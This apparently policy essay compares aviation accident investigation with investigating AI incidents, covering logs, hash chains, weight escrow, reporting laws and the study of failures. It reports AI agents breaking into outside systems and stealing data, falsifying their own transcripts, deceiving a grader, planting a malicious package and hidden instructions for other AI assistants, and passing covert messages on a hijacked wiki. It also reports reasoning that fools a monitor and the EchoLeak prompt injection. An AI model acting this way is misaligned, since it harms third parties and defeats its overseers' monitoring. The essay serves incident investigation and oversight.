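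The weights are the closest equivalent to the aircraft, since they determine how the model responds to its input. If a model has never been released, one company may hold every copy. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype, so after OpenAI deactivated it, no foreign government could have found another copy to examine.

Training records can explain why the weights turned out as they did. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An outsider with the finished model could have confirmed the flattery but would have needed a record of the changes to investigate its cause.

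The victim's logs are the most like wreckage in that the developer doesn't control them. If an AI agent attacks a hospital in Kenya, some of the evidence will be in Kenya, where the authorities can order the hospital to preserve it. The logs may show what the agent accessed and when, but they are unlikely to show why it attacked or, as Hugging Face found, who ran it.

### Where AI evidence is better than wreckage

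Once a laboratory cuts open a broken part, nobody else can examine it uncut. Digital evidence can be copied, so five states could each receive the same transcript on the same day, confirm that their copies matched, and examine it with different methods. This is an advantage for a joint investigation, at least where the holder is willing to share. Developers may be reluctant, because they have trade secrets to protect and a copy of the weights would give another party the product itself.

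An AI agent's record may also contain a plan and the agent's written reasons for it. The cockpit recorder captured what the pilots of Flight 447 said, but BEA still needed a group of specialists in human behaviour to study why they had acted as they did. The group worked from September to December 2011.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to illustrate what such a record could settle. Hidden instructions in an email could make this AI assistant reveal confidential data. Nobody could tell from the public accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults might need different repairs, and the written reasoning could help to show which one occurred.

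A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and developers can accidentally make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore treat written reasoning more like a witness statement than a measurement.

The greatest difference is that investigators can run an AI model again. For Flight 447, BEA had flight data from other aircraft, and for MH370, Malaysia used a flight simulator to test how the plane might have turned, but neither could repeat the flight with the original pilots. To rerun a model, investigators need its weights, the exact settings, the original instructions and the software that connects it to its tools, as well as some way of imitating websites and servers that have since changed. These materials make a rerun possible,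 but they don't settle what it can prove.

### Why an ordinary log is not a flight recorder

An AI system's logs are comparable to a flight recorder in what they contain. Investigators may learn more about an agent's decisions from a full transcript than BEA learned about the pilots' decisions from 1,300 measurements. The comparison is much weaker on who controls the record.

The law required Air France to fit both recorders to the aircraft used for Flight 447. They were running before anyone knew that the flight would need investigating. During a flight, pilots cannot alter what a recorder already holds, though on many aircraft they can cut its power. The data recorder also came with a document explaining how to decode its data, so investigators did not have to guess what each number meant.

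Some rules require AI companies to keep records. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must retain documents about a serious incident for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Since 2023, China has required deepfake services to preserve records when they deal with illegal or harmful content, according to an earlier edition from the institute. But these duties apply only once someone has noticed an event and classified it correctly, and the most useful logs may be gone by then.

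There was also no equivalent of the decoding document. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU's draft code called for a root-cause analysis without explaining how to do one or what information to use. Ordinary logs are not protected from tampering by the system they describe. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

The 24 maintenance messages from Flight 447 are a closer comparison. The aircraft sent them for the airline's own use, and they survived because they had already reached the ground. They were genuine, and BEA could infer from them that ice was involved, but not that the aircraft had stalled.

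### Making companies keep the records

The simplest remedy is a legal duty to keep more records for longer. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. They suggest longer initial periods for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or view weapons-related material. Developers would also keep a history of changes to each model version. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal, would have the response team secure logs and record the model versions within six hours, before a preferred explanation becomes the official one.

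The 2026 breach shows why 30 days could be too short. OpenAI's agents started leaving notes for one another about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, the records of how the agents began communicating would have been gone about four weeks before the attack. An aircraft's recorders normally stop when it crashes, which preserves the last few hours. In an AI emergency, the system may keep running and overwriting its logs until someone notices.

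In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a policy brief on this problem, Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends that reporting laws specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and that they also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This wider coverage matters as much as the list of data. California officials had said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a preservation duty tied to that threshold would not have applied to it.

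GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify which agent did what. This would help a joint investigation from the first day, because a state can't ask a developer to preserve evidence until it knows which developer to ask.

Retention rules have drawbacks, because transcripts contain personal and confidential information, and keeping them longer exposes more of it to theft. A hospital may have good reasons to want a zero-retention contract, but it is also one of the places where investigators would most want a transcript. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who qualifies for these contracts, which would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. A law that makes an American company preserve its records doesn't by itself give a Kenyan investigator access to them or prove that they are genuine.

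### Logs that an outsider can check

Aviation has responded to lost recorders by getting some information off the aircraft during flight. BEA suggested in 2009 that regulators study regular transmission of basic flight data. After MH370, ICAO required airlines to track their largest aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. An AI developer could similarly send evidence to an outside body while the system is running, without having to reveal the contents.

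One way to do this is with a hash chain. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint depends on both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Suppose a log shows how many files an agent copied each minute. A toy rule could start with 10 as the first fingerprint, then make each new one by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits.

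| Minute | Files copied | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 × 7 + 12 = 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 5 | 82 × 7 + 5 = 579 | 79 |
| 3 | 40 | 79 × 7 + 40 = 593 | 93 |
| 4 | 3 | 93 × 7 + 3 = 654 | 54 |

Suppose someone changes the 40 to a 4 to hide the large transfer. The third fingerprint changes from 93 to 57, and the fourth from 54 to 02. An outside body that received the original fingerprints minute by minute can tell that the log was changed and that the first change is at minute 3.

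The outside copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and calculate new fingerprints to match. The toy rule is also far too weak, because a forger could change the last entry from 3 to 55 and still get 54. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint. Developers would also mix a random number into each entry so that the outside body couldn't discover the contents by guessing.

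Several states could hold the fingerprints for a joint investigation. Each could then check that the log it received after an emergency was the one that existed at the time, without having had to read the developer's data beforehand. This would give other states a reason to believe the evidence, and it would be cheap compared with searching an ocean floor.

A hash chain doesn't show whether a log entry was accurate when it was written. If an agent controls the program that writes the log, it can record that it copied four files when it copied forty, and the false entry will still pass the chain's check. The chain also can't restore a deleted entry. A second log that the agent can't reach, kept by the cloud company whose machines the agent runs on, would help because investigators could compare the two.

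*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses cloud companies as record-keepers of this kind and rates twenty ways of monitoring, checking or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, since that state could control the machines, the logs and the people who keep them. Outside record-keeping also fails when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because no cloud company is involved.

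### A copy of the weights in escrow

Escrow means leaving something with a third party that may release it only under agreed conditions. A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each model's weights and split the key between, say, its own government's investigators, a foreign authority and itself. After an emergency, the holders would combine their parts of the key to allow a supervised rerun of the model. The original model would still be available even if the developer had deleted its own copy or refused to cooperate.

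In a less ambitious version, a company would deposit only a fingerprint of the weights. Investigators could then check whether the model the company gave them was the one involved in the emergency, but the company could still refuse to give them any model.

An escrow rule that applied only to released models would have missed OpenAI's internal prototype, and one that covered every version produced during training would require enormous deposits. Developers would also have to deposit the settings and software needed for a rerun. The store would be a very attractive target for spies because it would hold several companies' most valuable models. Governments that already distrust one another would need to agree on where to put it and who could open it, and a developer's home state might refuse to let the weights leave the country.

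### Events that nobody logged

James Perry, head of incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged, and architecturally complex" in an abstract published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency. A company may start a temporary server for one task and erase it minutes later. If nobody recorded what happened there, no retention law, hash chain or deposited model can supply the missing record. Rerunning the model might show that it could have taken a particular action, but not whether it did.

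Investigators would then have to look for traces that someone else kept for other reasons. The satellite contacts that revealed MH370's path, for example, existed to maintain a communications link. An internet provider's traffic records or a cloud company's bills might show that an agent had used a particular server for eleven minutes, but probably not why.

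## A crash has a place and a time

Investigators start looking for traces once someone has noticed an event and a state has taken charge of it. When an airliner crashes on land, both usually happen within hours. An AI emergency may have no single location, and months can pass before anyone learns of it.

### What the crash site does

People near a crash see the smoke, so the event is obvious. The place determines which state must act and where the authorities must secure the evidence. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020), the State of Occurrence must guard the aircraft against theft, damage and decay, and photograph any evidence that might disappear. Its first message to other states gives the date and time, the latitude and longitude, and any difficulty in reaching the site.

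Annex 13 also has rules for cases in which location is less helpful:

- An aircraft counts as missing once the official search has ended without finding wreckage, and a missing aircraft is an accident.
- Two aircraft may nearly collide over a country whose authorities notice nothing. The State of Registry or the State of the Operator must then notify that country.
- An aircraft may fly on after a serious incident and take its recorders abroad. The State of Registry or the State of the Operator must hand over the recordings if the investigating state asks for them.

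The State of Registry must investigate a crash whenever the location "cannot definitely be established" as some state's territory. This covers crashes in the open ocean and aircraft that nobody can find, so Malaysia could lead the MH370 inquiry without knowing where the flight had ended. The nearest states must give what help they can. If the State of Registry does nothing, other states can ask to take over, as they can after a crash on land.

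When an airliner crashes outside any country's territory, aviation still has a way to choose a lead state, but only because every airliner carries marks that tie it to one country's register. AI agents have no such marks. The closest thing to a register may be the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires large AI developers to file their names, addresses and contacts with the state. It identifies the companies but not the agents they run.

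### How Anthropic found four break-ins

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar incidents. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 test runs and had broken into the live systems of three organisations in six of them. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

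| Model | What it did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found it in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic's July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database | PyPI's defences removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic's July search found the rest |
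| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Anthropic's July search |

All seven runs were hacking exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. (A further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing on 4 August, is separate, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.)

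Anthropic identified the first three incidents within a day of starting to look and told the victims on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three organisations at first. Neither of those two had noticed anything. Anthropic's July report did not name the organisations or the countries they were in, so a government could not have told from the report whether it was the State of Occurrence.

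The January incident took longer to find because the first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. By then the incident was about seven months old. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

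Each of these discoveries depended on an earlier one. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search, and preparations for an outside review turned up the January case. If Hugging Face's defences had been weaker, all four might still be unknown.

Events in public view can also go unnoticed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the activity after OpenAI's monitoring had missed it.

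### What companies must report

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of harm as a substitute for a crash site. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds:

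1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

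Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems report to national authorities under a separate part of the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

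| | Deadline | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The duty begins when a model goes on the market |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |

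In aviation, one broken arm is enough for an event to count as an accident. But an AI agent could shut down a hospital's computers for a week without meeting the American definition for AI, if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion.

### Why California and the EU received different answers

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of these laws. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

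Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met. They thought it would be harder to show that a breach with no injuries and limited losses had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

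Snow also gave his answer sixteen days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. The public did not yet know that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts, or how much effort they had put into deceiving a scoring program. Whether this amounts to deceiving OpenAI is debatable, but the office could not have considered it properly without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the law in general, saying that officials often cannot tell whether an incident qualifies until they have investigated it.

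GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but this doesn't prove that EU law required it to. The main model in the attack had never been on the market, which may put it outside Article 55. OpenAI may have notified them because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack, was already available to the public, or because OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is injured.

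OpenAI later filed a report on the German wiki too. The Next Web found that nobody had explained which obligation the report was meeting, and a European Commission spokesperson would not give its date. Delays may now be expensive. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

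American law could have been stricter. Booth quotes Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's act, as saying that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the breach, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. By August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A report doesn't necessarily lead to an investigation, either. GovAI notes that the EU's rules require no independent outside inquiry. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An air accident notification can be equally brief, but the State of Occurrence must then investigate.

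### One event in four countries

Suppose a Canadian company develops an AI model, and a Brazilian medical supplier uses it as an agent to collect unpaid bills. The agent runs in a data centre in Finland. In early March it uses stolen passwords to enter the ordering systems of three hospitals in Kenya, where it cancels deliveries until the hospitals pay. Three weeks later one hospital runs out of insulin and a patient dies, but the staff assume a clerk made a mistake.

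| Fact | Needed to open an inquiry? | Helps decide who leads? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient died after someone cancelled the deliveries | Yes | Yes, it points to Kenya |
| An AI agent probably cancelled them | Yes | No |
| The supplier that deployed the agent is Brazilian | No | Yes |
| The developer is Canadian | No | Yes |
| The agent ran in Finland | No | Possibly |

Kenya could open an inquiry with only the first two facts. It would soon need the other three to find the evidence, because the supplier's records are in Brazil, the developer's are in Canada and the server logs are in Finland. But it could start before settling which country was responsible for the agent.

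Annex 13 has a role that reasonably fits each country. Kenya would be the State of Occurrence, Brazil the State of the Operator and Canada the State of Design. Finland resembles a country whose airport or air traffic control the aircraft had used. Such a state must give the investigators any relevant information it has, and it can appoint an accredited representative if it provides information on request.

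Investigators would find it hard to tell that an AI agent was involved. The agent used real passwords, so the hospital's logs would show an employee cancelling an order. Kenya would have a clear right to investigate the patient's death, but might never discover that there had been an AI emergency.

### A default lead state and a clearer trigger

States could decide who leads an investigation with a rule about as short as the one for the high seas. For example, the state that suffered the worst harm could lead. If the harm was spread evenly, or the event was a near miss, the state of the organisation that deployed the agent could lead. If nobody could identify that organisation, the developer's state could lead. As in aviation, a state that did not want to lead could delegate the job.

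Under this rule the United States would have led the inquiries into all four Anthropic incidents, unless a victim's country could show serious harm. Other governments might well dislike that, since most of the leading developers are American, but the alternative is to negotiate over each case while logs expire. Aviation has accepted similar awkwardness, as when France led the Flight 447 inquiry. Which state leads also matters less when the others have a right to take part. A default rule could therefore close the jurisdiction gap without any company or government having to want something different.

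States would also need to agree on which events count. A single death or serious injury would be a simpler trigger than 50, and an official in any country could apply it. Near misses are harder to agree on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have caused harm but did not, and reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

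The paper's definition of a near miss, taken literally, would cover a large share of ordinary software faults. Annex 13's definition is narrower because it requires a high probability of an accident, and the annex also lists examples.

A similar list for AI could begin with any case where an agent enters an outside organisation's live system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face breach, all four Anthropic incidents and perhaps the German wiki. Nobody would have to decide what the model had intended. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A trigger based on the model's motives would therefore have produced different results in July and September.

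Arnold and Llerena propose wider criteria, including whether an event was unexpected or revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. These would suit a confidential report to a national regulator, but they are too vague for opening an international inquiry. GovAI would require developers to report the most serious incidents and near misses, and would have outsiders investigate them. Reporting need not create much paperwork, at least for break-ins of this kind, since Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have produced four reports.

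### Events that nobody notices

Reporting deadlines start only when someone learns of the event. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied to Anthropic's January incident, and the incident had qualified, the report would not have been due until August. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report.

Strict reporting rules could discourage companies from looking for incidents. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The European Commission has already said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Both ideas resemble aviation's rule against blame. They would help with events that a company has found and would rather keep quiet, but not with events it has missed.

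Better identification of agents, which GovAI also recommends, would partly close the gap. A developer could have its agents attach a signed identifier to every request they send to another computer, as an aircraft carries registration marks. The Kenyan hospitals' logs might then have shown that an AI agent was using the clerk's account. But an agent breaking into a system may drop its identifier or work through someone else's machine. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, registered on PyPI with a disposable email address. Anyone running an open-weight model could also remove the identifier.

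Victims could also ask the developers. A hospital would submit the time and network address of an intrusion, and each developer would have to check whether one of its agents was responsible. This would be more reliable because it depends on the developer's records of outgoing traffic rather than the agent's honesty. It still works only if the victim has noticed the intrusion.

The remaining option is for developers to monitor their own agents, though a law can more easily require monitoring than ensure that it works. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor the system on which it ran models under test. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents and found that those able to block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. A second type, which reviews an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack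 because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

Sealed test environments allow a much simpler check. An agent that isn't allowed to use the internet should make no outside connections, so a single one is enough reason to stop the test, whatever the agent has written. Airlines similarly notice a missing aircraft because they know when it should have landed. But the Brazilian supplier's agent was supposed to be online and had good reason to contact hospitals, so its connections would have looked normal until the insulin ran out.

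## Crash investigators have a mature science of failure

Once someone has noticed an event and secured the records, investigators still have to explain it. Air crash investigators can draw on decades of earlier cases and on laboratory methods that engineers everywhere accept. AI investigators have some promising methods, but few people have tried them on a real incident.

### From debris to cause

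Crash investigators begin with types of marks that earlier investigators have already explained. A metal part that cracked slowly over many flights often has fine curved lines across the broken surface, unlike a part that snapped under a single heavy load. Investigators can also use a warning lamp's filament to judge whether the lamp was lit at impact, because a hot filament stretches and a cold one tends to shatter.

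If the marks are inconclusive, investigators test the parts. USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Its recorder did not store the rudder's position, so investigators used computer simulations to work out which rudder movement would reproduce the recorded flight. They also chilled the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder, pumped hot fluid into it, and found that its valve could jam. Further work showed that a jam could move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The NTSB took four and a half years to conclude that this had most likely caused the crash.

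Investigators can analyse human error with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues cite as an example for AI. It sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that made it more likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Investigators who find that a pilot made a mistake therefore have three more levels to examine.

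Investigators also have to rule out rival explanations, which they do by asking what trace each would have left. On Flight 447, for example, the oxygen masks were still stowed, which ruled out a loss of cabin pressure. Several explanations for MH370 remain possible only because nobody has the evidence to test them.

### The Comet and the water tank

Engineers built part of this science by investigating crashes. In 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers didn't know the cause, so they made dozens of modifications to guard against fire and other suspected faults. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

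The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, led the technical work. Its engineers suspected metal fatigue in the cabin, because each flight stretches the skin as the cabin is pressurised and relaxes it on the way down. They put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the cabin to imitate repeated flights, while jacks flexed the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split without exploding, and the engineers could see where the crack had started.

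This Comet had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. After roughly 1,830 more simulated in the tank, the cabin split open from a fatigue crack beside one of the openings in its skin. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900, both fewer than the test aircraft's total of about 3,060, but fatigue life varies a lot between apparently identical structures.

De Havilland's own tests had suggested a far longer life, because a section of cabin had survived at least 16,000 pressure cycles. But the company had earlier loaded the same section to about twice its working pressure. That had permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, which slowed the growth of cracks, so the section no longer represented a Comet in service.

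The wreckage confirmed that a Comet in service had failed in the same way as the one in the tank. The Royal Navy recovered most of the Elba aircraft, including a piece of cabin roof with signs of fatigue next to an aerial window. A court of inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded in 1955 that fatigue had destroyed the aircraft. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court said only that the same explanation appeared to apply to that crash. Engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century, but they had underestimated the stress around openings in a pressurised cabin. Fatigue tests on complete airframes later became a normal part of designing an airliner.

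### The same steps for an AI model

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR published a framework for outside investigations of AI behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers the behaviour, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers the cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

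METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Together with an optional retraining experiment, this gives a sequence comparable to the one that leads from debris to cause:

| Step | What it can show | What investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run | What the agent did, and in what order | Transcripts and server logs |
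| Rerun the model | How often it repeats the behaviour | The model, its settings and an imitation of its surroundings |
| Change one feature of the situation | Which circumstances affect the behaviour | The same, and many more runs |
| Search the training data | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training, and whether it earned a reward | The developer's training records |
| Retrain without a suspected ingredient | Whether that ingredient contributed | Training data, software and a lot of computing power |

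To search the training data, investigators would give an AI model a written description of the behaviour and have it flag similar episodes. The final step, called an ablation, is the most convincing and the most expensive. Developers train models in stages, so investigators may not have to retrain from the beginning. In an informal research update, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind attributed the safety properties of its Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. In one test, the model had to speed up a program without editing the script that timed it, and the team measured how often it cheated.

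METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its researchers accepted terms from OpenAI the next day that ruled out the questions about training. The main model was also unavailable, so they could do little beyond the first step.

Investigators also need some idea of which features to change and what to search for. Ezell and colleagues list candidates in three categories. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors are the circumstances of one run, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. These errors come last in the causal chain, and the other two categories help explain them.

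### Replaying the attack by Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has gone furthest with the second and third steps. In July 2026 it tested models on hacking exercises with live internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. It found 19 cases, in 10 of 122 runs, in which an agent took unauthorised action involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, which occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

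In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not tell how far the model believed this.

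Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task must periodically condense its earlier work into a summary, because it can process only so much text at once. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

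They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns against a simulated internet, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 for each model.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 started to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 additions, it carried on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it carried on in 3 of 25 runs.

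Mythos 5 probably didn't attack only because it lacked information. The misleading wording in the original summary wasn't necessary for the attack either, since the model continued without it. The gap between its answers and its actions is harder to explain. AISI suggests that training to behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Being asked may also have drawn the model's attention to harm it would otherwise have ignored. Only 11–57% of the runs with attacks, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

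When AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for answering no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's project as evidence that an AI agent ran it, but human programmers who use Claude have the same file. In 12%, it cited a system date of 2026 as evidence that the environment was artificial, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

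The researchers identified fifteen such arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models used them less often, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reach whichever conclusion let it continue the task. This reading is reasonable, but the researchers compiled the list themselves and used another Claude model, Opus 5, to find the arguments in the answers.

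AISI did not establish why Mythos 5 behaved this way. It suspects the cause was training that favours completing tasks, but describes its evidence as "relatively indirect" because it had no details of the training process. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, AISI documented a cognitive error thoroughly, tested several contextual factors and could only guess at the system factor.

The inquiry is an imperfect precedent for states because AISI had set up the test in which the attack occurred and was partly investigating itself. The arrangements for sharing evidence are more encouraging. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read complete transcripts, a larger group could read redacted ones, and each organisation published its own analysis. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. States could give accredited representatives similar access to evidence.

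### No agreed names for failures

A joint investigation also needs a common vocabulary. An engineer in any country can tell whether a crack was caused by fatigue, but no comparable test exists for "motivated reasoning". Anthropic described Mythos 5's conduct in the same incident as "a severe form of dishonesty". Both descriptions could be right, but they suggest different lines of inquiry, and a third government would have no standard method for choosing between them.

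*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the schemes people use to classify AI incidents, some by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its entries. Sidhu and colleagues think several schemes can usefully coexist because the schemes serve different purposes. They are more concerned about inconsistent definitions, which determine what companies must report. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins if the same model fails in many places, which makes it hard to count how often a fault occurs.

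Even without a complete theory of AI behaviour, states could improve on this by agreeing on a small set of standard reruns, each with a published method, and describing behaviour by the results. "Continued after a clear warning in 3 of 25 runs" means the same in London and Nairobi, even if the two governments use different names for the behaviour.

### How many reruns are enough

Two identical aircraft parts under the same load usually fail in similar ways, though not after the same number of flights. An AI model normally chooses each word partly at random, so given the same input it may attack in one run and not in the next. So investigators have to measure how often a behaviour occurs, which takes more runs than most people expect.

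If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, investigators need 299 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The chance that *n* runs all show nothing is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If investigators stopped after 25 runs, they would have a 78% chance of missing the behaviour.

Finding out whether some feature of the situation matters takes more runs still. Investigators compare the rate with the feature, *p*₁, and without it, *p*₂. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each condition is

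*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the feature makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Rate with the feature | Rate without it | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
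| 10% | 5% | 435 |
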